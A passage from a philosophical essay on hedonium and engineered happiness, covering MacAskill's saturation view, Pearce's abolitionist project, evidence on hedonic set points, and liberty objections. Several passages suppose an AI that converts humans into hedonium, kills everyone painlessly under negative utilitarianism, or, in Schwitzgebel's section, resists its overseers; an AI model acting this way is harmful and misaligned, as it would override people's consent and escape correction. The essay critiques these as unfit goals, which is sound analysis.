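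He proposes that similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel in the dark. Each happy experience shines a light on its own spot and those nearby, and a spot that is already bright gains little from another light. On this view, a good future contains as wide a range of happy experiences as possible.

MacAskill illustrates this with a simple formula, in which *x* units of well-being of one kind are worth *x* / (*x* + 1). Suppose an AI can produce nine units of well-being, and there are only three kinds of experience, with no overlap between them. If it puts all nine units into one kind, the value is

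9 / 10 = 0.9

If it puts three units into each kind, the value is

3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 2.25

Even a trillion units of one kind would be worth less than 1. The full version has vastly more kinds, perhaps trillions of trillions, and it takes a great many copies before their value falls noticeably. In a follow-up post replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill stresses that two blissful copies are still much better than one. His view would agree closely with total utilitarianism for populations the size of ours, but it would disagree about converting whole galaxies, which is the case that matters for hedonium.

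The view also avoids the repugnant conclusion if barely happy experiences can light only a small part of the wheel. MacAskill admits that one reason to assume this is that it gives the right answer. His better reason is that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in a barely pleasant form.

Another advantage of MacAskill's view is that it puts an upper limit on the value of the future, which would make an AI much less reckless. An AI that maximises total well-being would give up a guaranteed utopia for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently larger one. On MacAskill's view, if the utopia is worth *U* and the best possible future is worth *V*, no gamble between a better future and nothing is worth taking when its chance of success is below *U*/*V*.

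The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill answers that anyone who thinks art or nature valuable in itself already accepts that such a change can be an improvement. This is a reasonable answer, but it means giving up the principle, which many utilitarians like, that whatever makes the world better must be better for someone.

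Suffering is a more serious problem. If each additional similar pain also counts for less, a world with 99 units of one kind of torture has a badness of 0.99 on the simple formula, and another 900 units would raise it only to 0.999. An AI that followed this rule could accept all that extra torture in exchange for a small improvement somewhere else. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. He could instead count every unit of suffering in full, but neither version is fit to be a powerful AI's final target. Happiness would still have an upper limit in the second version, so an AI might sacrifice an almost certain utopia to avoid a tiny risk of enough suffering.

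The saturation view gives human life a place in the best future, but perhaps a small one. MacAskill thinks that a future whose inhabitants were all descended from humans or modelled on them might achieve only a fraction of what is possible, even if it were very diverse. And if what counts is the kind of experience, simulated people could supply the human kinds just as well as we do.

### Would hedonium feel anything, and what would it cost?

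The fourth premise is that specially arranged matter is the most efficient source of pleasure. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, describes shortcuts that a hedonist AI might take to produce pleasure efficiently. It could leave out memory, perception and language, and simulate only the brain's reward circuits. It might simulate these coarsely, skip the details of individual neurons, or look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them. Several minds might also share most of their machinery.

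Each shortcut saves energy but also removes something we associate with consciousness. We have never met a mind that feels bliss and has no memory, perception or thought. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. If one of these theories is right, the most energy-efficient hedonium might consist of countless tiny minds. If the theory the AI relies on is wrong, the AI will fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. An AI looking for whatever meets its definition of pleasure using the least energy is especially likely to find the cases where the definition fails.

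This doubt is a much better argument for waiting than for keeping humans in the long run. In the earlier example, blissful minds produced 25 units of pleasure per joule, 500 times as much as human brains. If there is only a 1% chance that they feel anything, their expected pleasure is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 units per joule, which is still five times the human figure. Humans would produce more expected pleasure per joule only if the chance were below 1 in 500. But a careful utilitarian could first spend a few thousand years studying consciousness. That delay would be short compared with the billions of years for which the stars will shine, and it could prevent an enormous mistake.

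It is also unclear what a unit of pleasure is. Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, argues that one experience can be bigger than another of equal intensity, much as one visual field can be wider than another. If so, an AI that measured only intensity would miscalculate total pleasure. A large mind might contain more pleasure than a small one that felt just as good, so without a way to measure size, nobody could tell which mind produced pleasure more efficiently.

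Shulman asked in his 2012 essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, whether the best hardware for pleasure would use more or less energy than the best hardware for pain. Knutsson replies that this leaves out the difficulty of designing and building the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make. That possibility makes a project to mass-produce feelings more dangerous if anyone gets it wrong or misuses it, but it does not refute the fourth premise.

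Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that diminishing returns would change what the AI built. Better experiences may take more and more effort to produce, so that the last improvements on each planet are hardly worth making. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's first year of work on a planet yields 60 units of pleasure, its second year 20 more and its third 10 more. Three years on one planet yield 90 units, but a year on each of three planets yields 180, if we ignore travel. While new planets are within reach, the robot should do a mediocre job and move on. When expansion slows or time is short, it should go back and improve what it has.

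So an AI that maximised pleasure might fill much of the universe with mild contentment, closer to Parfit's potatoes and Muzak than to ecstasy, because that produced more total pleasure from the same resources. This matters to anyone attracted to hedonium by the thought of boundless bliss, since the AI would be maximising the total and would produce bliss only as a means to it. Humans gain nothing from this, because machines could probably produce mild contentment with fewer resources than we need.

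### Is hedonium what we already want?

The argument so far has assumed that some outcomes are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Some anti-realists defend hedonium without this assumption. They claim that an AI aligned with our wishes would make it, and that we resist only because we mistake familiar signs of value for value itself. Similarly, someone who wants as much money as possible but has only ever seen one-dollar bills might choose a big pile of them over a small pile of hundreds, because they have learned to judge money by the size of the pile.

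On this account, our preference for humans is one such mistake. If our descendants slowly evolved into a cleverer, happier species, we would still care about them, so what we really care about must be consciousness. Our love of variety is supposedly another mistake. Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall sounds better than ten seconds on the beach, even if every second is equally enjoyable. But perhaps it sounds better only because we imagine an extra thrill at the change of scene, when any such thrill is already included in the enjoyment of each second. Defenders conclude that a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss would be better than a comfortable and varied ordinary life.

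This argument is partly right. People can be wrong about what they want, and it is easy to count the pleasure of novelty twice. Our descendants' species may well matter less to us than what their lives are like. But the argument then moves from these examples to the general claim that a full description of everyone's experiences describes everything, so nothing can matter except how good each experience is, and we should simply add them up.

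This does not follow. Even if only experiences matter, two worlds can differ in how varied their experiences are, and a person may care about that. MacAskill's view is one example, and it can be stated entirely in terms of experiences. Many people also want things that are not experiences. Someone who wants real friends, for instance, does not get them by feeling as if they have them. Nine in ten of Rowland's participants thought it better for Boris to live in reality even though this would make him no happier.

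The argument also relies on two meanings of "valence", the measure its defenders use to rate experiences. Sometimes it means how happy an experience is, and sometimes how much we would prefer to have it. If valence means happiness, we may not want as much of it as possible. If it means preference, then the life at the blank wall doesn't have very high valence for someone who understands it and still doesn't want it. A moral realist could tell this person that they are wrong about what is good, but an anti-realist can only ask them to think again. If they do so carefully and still don't want hedonium, an AI that made it would not be giving them what they want.

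## Can well-being be engineered in living beings, and is there a duty to do it?

An AI could raise well-being by helping to change how living creatures feel, without making hedonium or replacing anyone. In his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce (1995) proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with happiness far beyond anything people now feel. He wants to create this happiness in living brains because he doubts that digital computers will ever be conscious.

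His argument has four steps.

1. Better circumstances do not lift people's mood for long. Lottery winners and newly-weds soon drift back towards their hedonic set point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events.
2. The set point depends on genes and brain chemistry, and people will learn to change both.
3. Suffering is bad wherever it occurs, whoever feels it.
4. So people ought to change the biology.

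For the third step, Pearce relies on an argument much like Rawlette's. Pearce and Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, discuss a hypothetical link between two brains that lets a sceptic feel someone else's agony. Pearce expects the sceptic to recognise at once that the agony is bad. Anti-realists can answer this as they answer Rawlette, but many could still support the programme.

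Pearce sees three ways to change mood: electrodes, drugs and genes. He prefers genes, because children could then be born with a higher set point for mood and would not need medicine all their lives. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, he says he thinks routine gene therapy for mood is decades away at best, and fears that suffering will last for several more centuries. A superintelligence might speed up the science, but many of the delays he expects are social. For example, parents all over the world would have to agree to edit their children's genes.

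### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants minds to experience gradients of bliss, meaning that some experiences would feel better than others but none would feel bad. He does not want everyone to feel the greatest possible pleasure all the time. If human experience now ranges from −10 to +10, he imagines a future range from +70 to +100.

He thinks that such minds could still learn and look after themselves, because behaviour depends on differences between feelings. Suppose that touching a hot stove feels like −8 and holding a warm cup feels like +2. Now add 85 to every experience. The stove feels like 77 and the cup like 87, so you would still let go of the stove and pick up the cup. If *a* and *b* are how two options feel now, and *c* is the amount added to both, then

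(*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*

Choices that affect how long you live are an exception. Every extra hour would be worth more, so you would be more careful to stay alive. But if everything felt maximally pleasant, the stove and the cup would both feel like 100, and you would have no reason to let go.

*The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of a talk by Pearce on HedWeb, mentions two groups whose lives suggest that people could be motivated by degrees of well-being alone. Some people with lifelong depression are motivated by degrees of misery, so motivation apparently doesn't require both happiness and suffering. Hyperthymic people, who are exceptionally cheerful without being manic, still respond to events and are often energetic and creative. Pearce adds that people could keep most of their preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart, but would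 enjoy both much more.

Pearce admits to Joy that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. He expects the change to transform life beyond recognition, and when Joy asks whether human-like minds have any place in the future, he says no. Someone who wants to preserve humanity could therefore accept a modest rise in the set point and still reject the future Pearce hopes it will lead to.

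### Suffering first

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. In his version the priority is absolute, so he would always choose the outcome with less suffering and consider happiness only to break a tie. Three imaginary worlds show how much this differs from maximising total well-being.

| World | Pleasure | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
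| A joyful city that depends on tormenting one child | 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 |
| A quiet village with a few ordinary troubles | 100 | 9 | 91 |
| An empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total utilitarian ranks the city first, then the village, then the empty world, and Pearce ranks them in reverse. The city comes from a story by Ursula Le Guin in which a few citizens walk away after learning about the child. Pearce says he would walk away too.

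He also accepts the more alarming half of the ranking. He told Raal that he would press a switch that ended all suffering by ending all life, if one existed, although in practice he wants the law to treat life as sacred. He hesitates over whether someone should painlessly destroy a blissful civilisation to prevent a single pinprick. He answers that fear of being destroyed would cause much more suffering than the pinprick. That is a good reason not to announce such a policy, but it does not apply to a civilisation that has no warning.

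Pearce argues that negative utilitarianism is less dangerous than classical utilitarianism because it would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation and make hedonium. But when neither of two outcomes contains suffering, his tie-breaker favours the one with more pleasure, which seems to oblige the superintelligence to make hedonium after all. In a world that contains suffering, like ours, a negative utilitarian AI would also have a reason to kill everyone if it could do so painlessly.

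Pearce's ranking would therefore be a terrible final goal for a powerful AI. This doesn't refute his programme, which he says people can support without being negative utilitarians.

### Do people return to a set point?

The best-known evidence for Pearce's first step is a small American study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman and colleagues, 1978). It compared how happy 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents and 22 other people said they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, barely above the comparison group's 3.8. The accident victims averaged 3.0, which is higher than many people would guess but clearly lower than the other two groups. Nobody had measured any group's happiness before the wins and accidents.

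Later studies followed the same people for years. Richard Lucas and colleagues used a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life. They partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their old level of satisfaction, even after finding work again. Widows and widowers took most of a decade to get close to their old level.

Disability had a more lasting effect. In German and British surveys, Lucas found that long-term disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and that people adapted very little afterwards. HedWeb, however, refers to studies suggesting that six months after an accident that paralyses all four limbs, people are typically no more unhappy than before it.

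Good fortune can also have lasting effects. In a 2020 study of Swedish lottery players, people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The effect on their happiness was smaller, which partly defends Pearce's claim, since it is about how people feel. Most of these surveys measure how people judge their lives, and a person can judge their life to be going better without feeling much better from day to day.

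The blogger reductholism points out in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* that Pearce conflates the idea that people adapt to events with the idea that genes fix the level of well-being to which they return. Either could be true without the other. The essay also cites the psychologist Robert Cummins, who found that each person's well-being normally stays within a band of 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Even if genes set the position of the band, it would matter a great deal whether someone lived near the top or the bottom of it.

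So people do adapt, but not completely enough to support Pearce's claim that social reform cannot make them lastingly happier. Preventing unemployment and disability probably would make them lastingly happier. This doesn't refute his case for changing biology, but it makes biological change one method among several.

### How much do genes explain?

Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in happiness, genes probably explain the difference. The simplest formula for heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

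*h*² = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. With invented correlations of 0.42 and 0.23, heritability would be 0.38, or 38%.

According to reductholism, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated in 1996 that genes explain 44 to 52% of the variation in well-being at any one time, and close to 80% of the part that stays stable over the years. Income, education, marriage and social status each seemed to matter very little. A 2015 review by Meike Bartels pooled many twin studies and found a lower average of 36%.

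Circumstances may still be able to change the set point despite these figures. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries have grown much taller as their diets improved. We also cannot infer from the figures how far genetic engineering could raise the set point, because twin studies compare existing people, none of whom has a set point of +70.

reductholism sees a tension in Pearce's position, since the set point must be too stable for social reform to move and yet easy enough for genetic engineers to move. This is not a contradiction. Opening a window does little to a room with a good thermostat, but turning the dial does a lot. The harder problem is that mood has no single dial. Pearce (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of genetic variants each have a small effect, and that nobody can yet edit dozens of them at once in an embryo. He nevertheless told Raal that changing a handful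 of genes could greatly reduce misery, and one woman's genes are his best evidence for this.

### The woman who feels little pain

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, came to researchers' attention in her sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after an operation on her hand. Habib and colleagues described her case in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. She has a fairly common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She is also missing a stretch of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT, which normally helps keep FAAH active. Her body therefore breaks down less anandamide, and her blood contains more of it.

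She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has had many cuts and burns, and sometimes noticed her skin was burning only when she smelled it. One of her hips was badly worn before anyone knew there was a problem. She also reported memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence.

Pearce calls her "the proof of concept". She has raised children and held a job, which shows that a person can live a competent life without much pain or anxiety. But one case doesn't show how often such a life goes well. Researchers could find her only because she had survived into her sixties, and they would have missed anyone with the same genes who had died of an unnoticed injury. Her genes may not be the only reason she is cheerful. The people around her, who do feel pain and fear, may also have kept her out of danger.

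Another case points the other way. In 2006 geneticists reported on several Pakistani families with a mutation in a different gene, SCN9A, that prevents people from feeling any pain. The geneticists had heard about a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof.

A trial of a drug that mimics part of Cameron's chemistry is more informative than either case. In the trial, published in 2012, people with painful knee arthritis took a drug that blocked more than 96% of the FAAH enzyme's activity. After two weeks, they were in no less pain than when they took a placebo. Perhaps the enzyme has to be less active from birth, or FAAH-OUT also matters in some other way. The trial provides little evidence about mood, but it is a reason not to assume that changing the one enzyme we understand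 best would give other people Cameron's life.

### Electrodes in the brain

In the 1950s James Olds and colleagues put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay by Pearce, describes rats that pressed up to 10,000 times an hour, kept going for a day and a night without rest, and crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. The rats did not seem to tire of the stimulation, and the essay concludes that people can get bored of anything except pleasure itself.

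The experiments might instead show that the rats never stopped wanting the stimulation. The same essay acknowledges that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and for pleasure, and that much of what Olds stimulated may belong to the wanting system. Pearce told Raal that the so-called pleasure centres are probably better described as "desire centers". One human case looks more like addiction than bliss. A 1986 report describes a woman with an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain who stimulated herself all day and neglected her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and at times begged her relatives to limit her access to the device.

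Doctors have also used electrodes to stimulate brain areas close to the reward circuits in people with severe depression. In an American trial published in 2015, 3 of the 15 patients who received stimulation improved substantially, and so did 2 of the 14 whose electrodes were switched off. A Dutch team then spent up to a year adjusting each patient's electrodes, and 10 of 25 improved. Some of these patients later had the stimulation switched on and off without being told when, and they were less depressed with it on. So electrodes can probably help some people who are very ill, but that doesn't show they could make healthy people permanently happier.

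### What pain and low mood are for

Pain protects us, so abolishing it could leave us worse off. In the 2006 article *The End of Suffering*, Katherine Power reports Nick Bostrom's view that much suffering is currently useful. For example, pain makes you pull your hand off a hot stove, and without it you would need some other mechanism that worked as fast.

Pearce suggests two ways to avoid injury without pain. Engineers could build artificial sensors like those that robots use to avoid damage, which he assumes robots do without feeling anything. Or engineers could reroute the nerves that now signal injury so that these nerves lead to cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A child with the second system would learn to avoid a hot stove because touching it would feel less wonderful than everything else.

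Leprosy patients ignored Paul Brand's warning sensors, which is evidence against the first idea. It is weaker evidence against the second, because Brand's signals neither hurt nor made anything less pleasant. Nobody has tested whether a sudden drop in well-being from +95 to +72 would make a person let go of a hot stove. Pain also interrupts whatever else we are doing, and someone who still felt very good might not stop to find out what was wrong. They would prefer +95 to +72, but that doesn't guarantee they would notice the danger in time.

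Low mood is harder to replace because its function is less clear. Anxiety makes people prepare for danger, and disappointment can lead them to give up on a hopeless plan. HedWeb proposes keeping "functional analogues" of anxiety, guilt and even depression, which would serve the same purposes without feeling bad. Bostrom agreed in 2006 that people might eventually abolish suffering in this way. But he advised going slowly, warning that hatred, jealousy and sadness all have natural functions and that people who carelessly reduced them could make their lives sterile.

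BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a revised summary of the manifesto, denies that lasting happiness has to reduce achievement. Evidence from people today is mixed. In 2007 Oishi, Diener and Lucas found that the very happiest people did best in close relationships, while slightly less happy people tended to earn more and stay in education longer. These are only correlations, and the differences in happiness are far smaller than those Pearce has in mind, but they suggest that a little discontent may be useful for some purposes, at least in minds like ours.

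### Relieving suffering and adding happiness

The case for a duty is strongest for severe suffering. Power recalls that some people objected to anaesthesia in the nineteenth century, and that Zurich outlawed it, because they thought pain was natural or a punishment for sin. Hardly anyone would now defend surgery without it. Pearce thinks people will come to see depression and despair as they now see the pain of such surgery. In a 2007 talk, he points out that someone who has caught their hand in a door does not want to hear about the finer things in life. When we are in agony, ending it comes first, and he sees no reason to treat other people's agony as less urgent. People who are not utilitarians can also agree that we should prevent a child from being born to a life of severe pain if we can do so safely.

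Whether anyone has a duty to make contented people happier is much less clear. Pearce says in the same talk that maximising happiness is less morally urgent than abolishing suffering. He later argued to Joy that negative utilitarians should also want superhuman bliss, because they want to eliminate even the faintest disappointment and boredom. But a mind whose experiences ranged from +1 to +20 would already be free of suffering. Moving it up to +70 would add a margin of safety and would otherwise matter only as a tie-breaker.

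Total utilitarians reject the distinction. Suppose a doctor has a single dose of a drug that would raise one person's mood by 10 units for a year. One patient is at −10 and another is at +5. Total well-being rises by the same amount whoever gets the drug, so a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer the first patient, unless treating that person would also help others more. Most of us would give it to the first patient. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, explains this choice without going as far as Pearce does. It gives priority to the first patient, but still places value on making the second happier and on the continued existence of people with good lives.

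The public may not want the extra happiness either. In a British poll from around 2006, which Power cites, 72% said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. In the same poll, 81% wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. The drug question did not separate people who were already content from those who were miserable, so the result is weak evidence of whether people who suffer would want help.

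Pearce would say that "normal" is a poor place to draw the line, since evolution set our normal mood to benefit our genes, and surgery without anaesthetic was once normal too. He is right that a normal mood can still be miserable. This is a reason to extend the duty to everyone who suffers, diagnosed or not, but not to people who aren't suffering. The difference matters most while the methods are new. A couple could reasonably accept a risky gene edit to spare their child a life of constant pain, but if the child would probably have been happy anyway, they would be taking the same risk to provide a benefit they don't owe the child.

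## Would engineering happiness violate liberty?

The objection from liberty differs from case to case, and it is strongest when someone has already refused. Doctors can ask an adult, who may agree or refuse. Parents who edit an embryo's genes for mood can't ask the child first. Engineers who design a new mind have nobody to ask, and they also decide what it will want.

### Adults who refuse

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. He argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He did allow people to argue and plead with one another. By this standard, an AI may tell a gloomy man how much happier he could be, but it may not raise his hedonic set point without his consent.

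One of Mill's reasons was that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone who wants to interfere. This reason gets weaker as those who interfere get smarter, and a superintelligence might predict the man's feelings much better than he can. Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and that living in one's own way is part of a good life. That reason still holds even if the AI knows best. But Mill was a utilitarian, and a hedonist AI could reply that people who are certain of bliss no longer need good judgement.

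Rights can protect people more firmly if they limit what anyone may do, however much good violating them would produce. Nozick called such limits side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose an AI could stop a gang from rewiring a thousand people's brains, but only by rewiring Ana's brain against her will. The AI should do it if the goal is to minimise violations of rights, but it may not if Ana's right is a side constraint.

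Many people who believe in constraints think that they give way when enough is at stake, and the pleasure in a universe of hedonium would exceed any finite threshold. But the AI doesn't need the people who refuse, and sparing them would sacrifice even less pleasure than Bostrom's compromise of leaving us the Milky Way. All human bodies together weigh roughly 500 million tonnes, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass.

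A recent short story published online imagines an AI or alien power that acts without asking for people's consent. The narrator, Emma, is six and a half, and a hedonium shockwave will arrive in ten days. She thinks everyone will be happy forever, and she looks forward to eating candy for dinner and becoming a princess who trains Pokémon. Her father has thrown out the calendars because they make her mother cry. Many readers assumed that the shockwave would break people up for materials, so nobody now alive would enjoy the happiness that followed.

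The readers disagreed about whether this would be wrong. One thought that a universe of the best possible experience would be better than one full of particular people, but that converting anyone by force would still be unethical. Another saw rights as a rule of thumb for producing well-being. On this view, evolution has already programmed us, without our consent, to cling to life even when we are miserable, so we can only choose between that programming and forced reprogramming by the shockwave.

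Nobody chose their own basic desires, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to replace them. If it did, a surgeon could operate on any patient who refused, because the patient didn't choose the brain that produced the refusal.

A third reader compared the shockwave to a parent who makes a child do something the child will only understand later. But a parent can appeal to the adult the child will become, who can look back and judge the parent's decision. If the shockwave destroys Emma, she can never look back and judge it. People whom an AI forcibly made happier without destroying them could, and they might well be grateful. It is unclear whether later gratitude would justify such a change, even when people agree to it in advance.

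### Adults who agree

Mill's principle would let an adult take a happiness drug. His main exception to freedom of contract is selling oneself into slavery, because that uses liberty to give up all later liberty. A permanent change that left someone unable to want anything else would be similar.

Other changes could give people more control over their lives. *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017) discusses second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Someone may wish they cared more about strangers and still not feel like giving them any money. Pearce hopes that future drugs will let us become "the kind of people we'd most like to be". Similarly, if a depressed woman wishes she wanted to see her friends, a drug that restores her desire to see them makes her freer.

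The harder problem is that a change can create the approval that seems to justify it. Suppose that an AI raises the mood of everyone who accepts its offer, and they all say afterwards that they are glad. If the treatment would make them glad whether or not it was good for them, then

P(glad | good for them) = P(glad | bad for them) = 1

and their gladness tells us nothing about which it was.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines a related problem, in which people unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. Elster calls the resulting wants adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The very poor may similarly come to want hardly anything. Elster suggests that we can rule out this explanation of people's wants if they are free to do otherwise. We could test the fox by putting the grapes within reach and seeing whether he eats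 them. The test is less useful for people with engineered moods, because engineers could leave people's options open but remove their desire to take them.

Derek Parfit gives a starker example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines offering to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is not unpleasant in itself, the dose gives no pleasure, and you will always have plenty of the drug. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, he has done you a great favour, because you now satisfy one more strong desire every day. Almost nobody would agree, and Parfit thinks a better desire theory would be based on what you want for your life as a whole. An AI that tried to maximise satisfied desires or approval might give people new desires, as Parfit's drug does, because that is easier than satisfying the ones they have.

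Consent is still possible. People who have children usually come to love them in a way they couldn't have before, yet we think people can consent to becoming parents. But we do need better evidence than the approval of people who have already changed. One option is a reversible trial, in which someone spends a month in a better mood, returns to their old one, and then decides. Their old mood could also mislead them, since a severely depressed person may see no point in a month they enjoyed. The best evidence would be that they favour the change both during the trial and after it.

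### Children

Habermas (2002), in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, argues that parents who design a child may damage the child's sense of freedom. He thinks that to live as free and equal people, we must each see ourselves as the "undivided author" of our own life. A woman who learns that her parents chose her temperament may feel that they are co-authors of her life.

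Parents also shape children by raising them, but children can argue with their parents and later reject what they were taught, whereas they can't argue with a gene. Parents and children also normally become equals eventually, but a designed person can never change places with the designer. Habermas allows genetic treatment for extreme suffering, because we can presume the child would agree to it. He also says his argument would no longer apply if the person could painlessly undo the change. Keeping the change secret wouldn't help, since the parents would then be deceiving the child as well.

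Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, asked why it should matter whether genes come from nature or from a designer. Genes that nobody chose also influence temperament, and neither a naturally gloomy child nor one engineered to be cheerful chose her own temperament. Habermas replies that once parents can choose their child's genes, she can hold them responsible for their decision. He recognises that this includes a decision to do nothing. A daughter who has been miserable all her life could ask why her parents left her that way.

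The reply shows that parents would be responsible for more, but not that designed people would be less able to run their own lives. Habermas admits that they might shrug and say "so what?" His argument is strongest when parents choose a trait that suits a particular life, such as mathematical talent, and their daughter wants to be a musician. But a cheerful temperament is useful in almost any life. Pearce reports that when he informally asks people what set point they would choose for a child, on a scale from −10 to +10, the average answer is +7 or +8. Habermas doubts that parents can be sure even of general advantages, and points out that people with very good memories may suffer because they can't forget.

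Mood also differs from talent because it affects whether the child will object. A child designed to excel at mathematics can still resent her parents for it, but a child designed to be content may be incapable of resentment. The conflict that worries Habermas would then never occur. Her contentment, however, would be no better evidence that the design was a success than the gladness of the altered adults.

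Defenders of genetic choice can also appeal to Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a couple have two embryos, one likely to become a gloomy child and the other a cheerful one. If they choose the cheerful one, that child can't complain that they should have chosen differently, because then she would not exist. As long as her life is worth living, the choice didn't make her worse off. The same would be true of the gloomy child if they had chosen that one. Parfit thought one choice could still be worse than the other, even though it was worse for nobody.

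This defence works better for choosing between embryos than for editing one. If doctors change a few genes that affect mood, the result is probably the same person with a different temperament, and she can say that they did it to her. Habermas draws a similar distinction, but adds that when a choice fixes someone's whole identity, other people can still criticise it even though that person can't. He is surely right, because otherwise designers could justify giving a new mind almost any character, as long as its life was worth living.

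### Minds that love to serve

Steve Petersen argues that we could create AI servants without wronging them. Some people decide, after thinking about it, that they are happy to wash dishes for a living. Petersen thinks that if this is a reasonable choice for a human, we could design an AI that would reason the same way and gladly wash our dishes.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to this for any AI with the moral status of a person. In earlier work, he and Mara Garza argued that an AI person should have a chance to question other people's values, and perhaps reject them, before it commits itself. They compared it to a human dishwasher, who has had a long childhood in which to do so. They also proposed designing such AIs to appreciate their own worth.

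Schwitzgebel's example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is intelligent and affectionate, and wants nothing more than to serve the girl who owns her. She never wishes she were free, and ends up satisfied in a junkyard. Schwitzgebel calls her creation a "beautiful, pleasant atrocity". He compares her to the talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel, which recommends parts of its own body to diners and then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Klara and the cow both fail to see that they matter as much as the people they serve.

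Schwitzgebel argues that this would be bad even if they are happy. Failing to recognise the worth of other people is clearly a serious failing, he says, and it would be odd if everyone deserved this recognition except oneself. He accepts that this argument won't persuade classical utilitarians, who would probably think a world full of delighted servants is a good one.

The argument is much stronger against the cow than against a contented dishwasher. Schwitzgebel himself describes a man called Cam, who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys it and has never looked for a grander job. Cam has his own interests, and the job suits them. An AI dishwasher that loved its work but would leave if its owner mistreated it would be more like Cam than like Klara. So the objection applies to minds that can't put themselves first, whether or not they enjoy being useful.

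Pruss (2026) makes the broader Kantian objection that people make artefacts for a purpose, so making a digital person treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is that it should live its own free life. The same reasoning seems to count against parents who have children for reasons of their own, such as wanting company, yet these parents often still treat their children as people whose lives are their own. But Pruss also objects that designers would determine what a digital person fundamentally cares about, and few parents have that much control.

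Schwitzgebel's position creates a safety problem. If an AI person should respect itself, it should also be able to resist people who oppress it, perhaps violently. He takes the danger from a hostile superintelligence seriously, so he can't treat this as a minor problem. One way to avoid it is not to build AIs that might be persons, but he doesn't expect anyone to settle which systems those are within twenty years.

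### What is missing from *Brave New World*?

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* is the usual warning against engineered happiness. Its World State grows children in bottles, divides them into five castes, and conditions them to like their place. Citizens who feel bad take a drug called soma. John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation, rejects all this and claims the right to be unhappy, along with the right to grow old, go hungry and catch typhoid.

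Pearce answers that people should also have "the right not to be unhappy". He thinks that most of what horrifies us in the novel has nothing to do with happiness. The state deliberately damages the brains of the lower castes, bans the study of history and stops scientific progress. Its citizens don't grieve for one another, and children get sweets when they are taken to watch people die. The citizens aren't very happy either, since soma only dulls bad feelings and several of the main characters are lonely, frustrated or humiliated. Pearce would give people drugs or genes that left them curious and made them kinder.

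We can test this answer by imagining a World State that has abolished the castes, reopened the libraries and laboratories, and replaced soma with Pearce's gradients of bliss. People there love their friends and miss them when they die. This would be a far better place, but the ten World Controllers would still decide what everybody's temperament should be. Pearce could restore the real relationships and knowledge that Huxley's citizens lack, but better drugs wouldn't give them any say in what kind of people they become.

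Pearce replies that happy people are harder to control. Rats and monkeys on antidepressants that affect serotonin become less submissive, and he suggests that happier humans would also stand up for themselves. He admits this is not decisive. The outcome also depends on which kind of happiness the authorities choose, since a government that wanted obedient citizens could pick something closer to soma.

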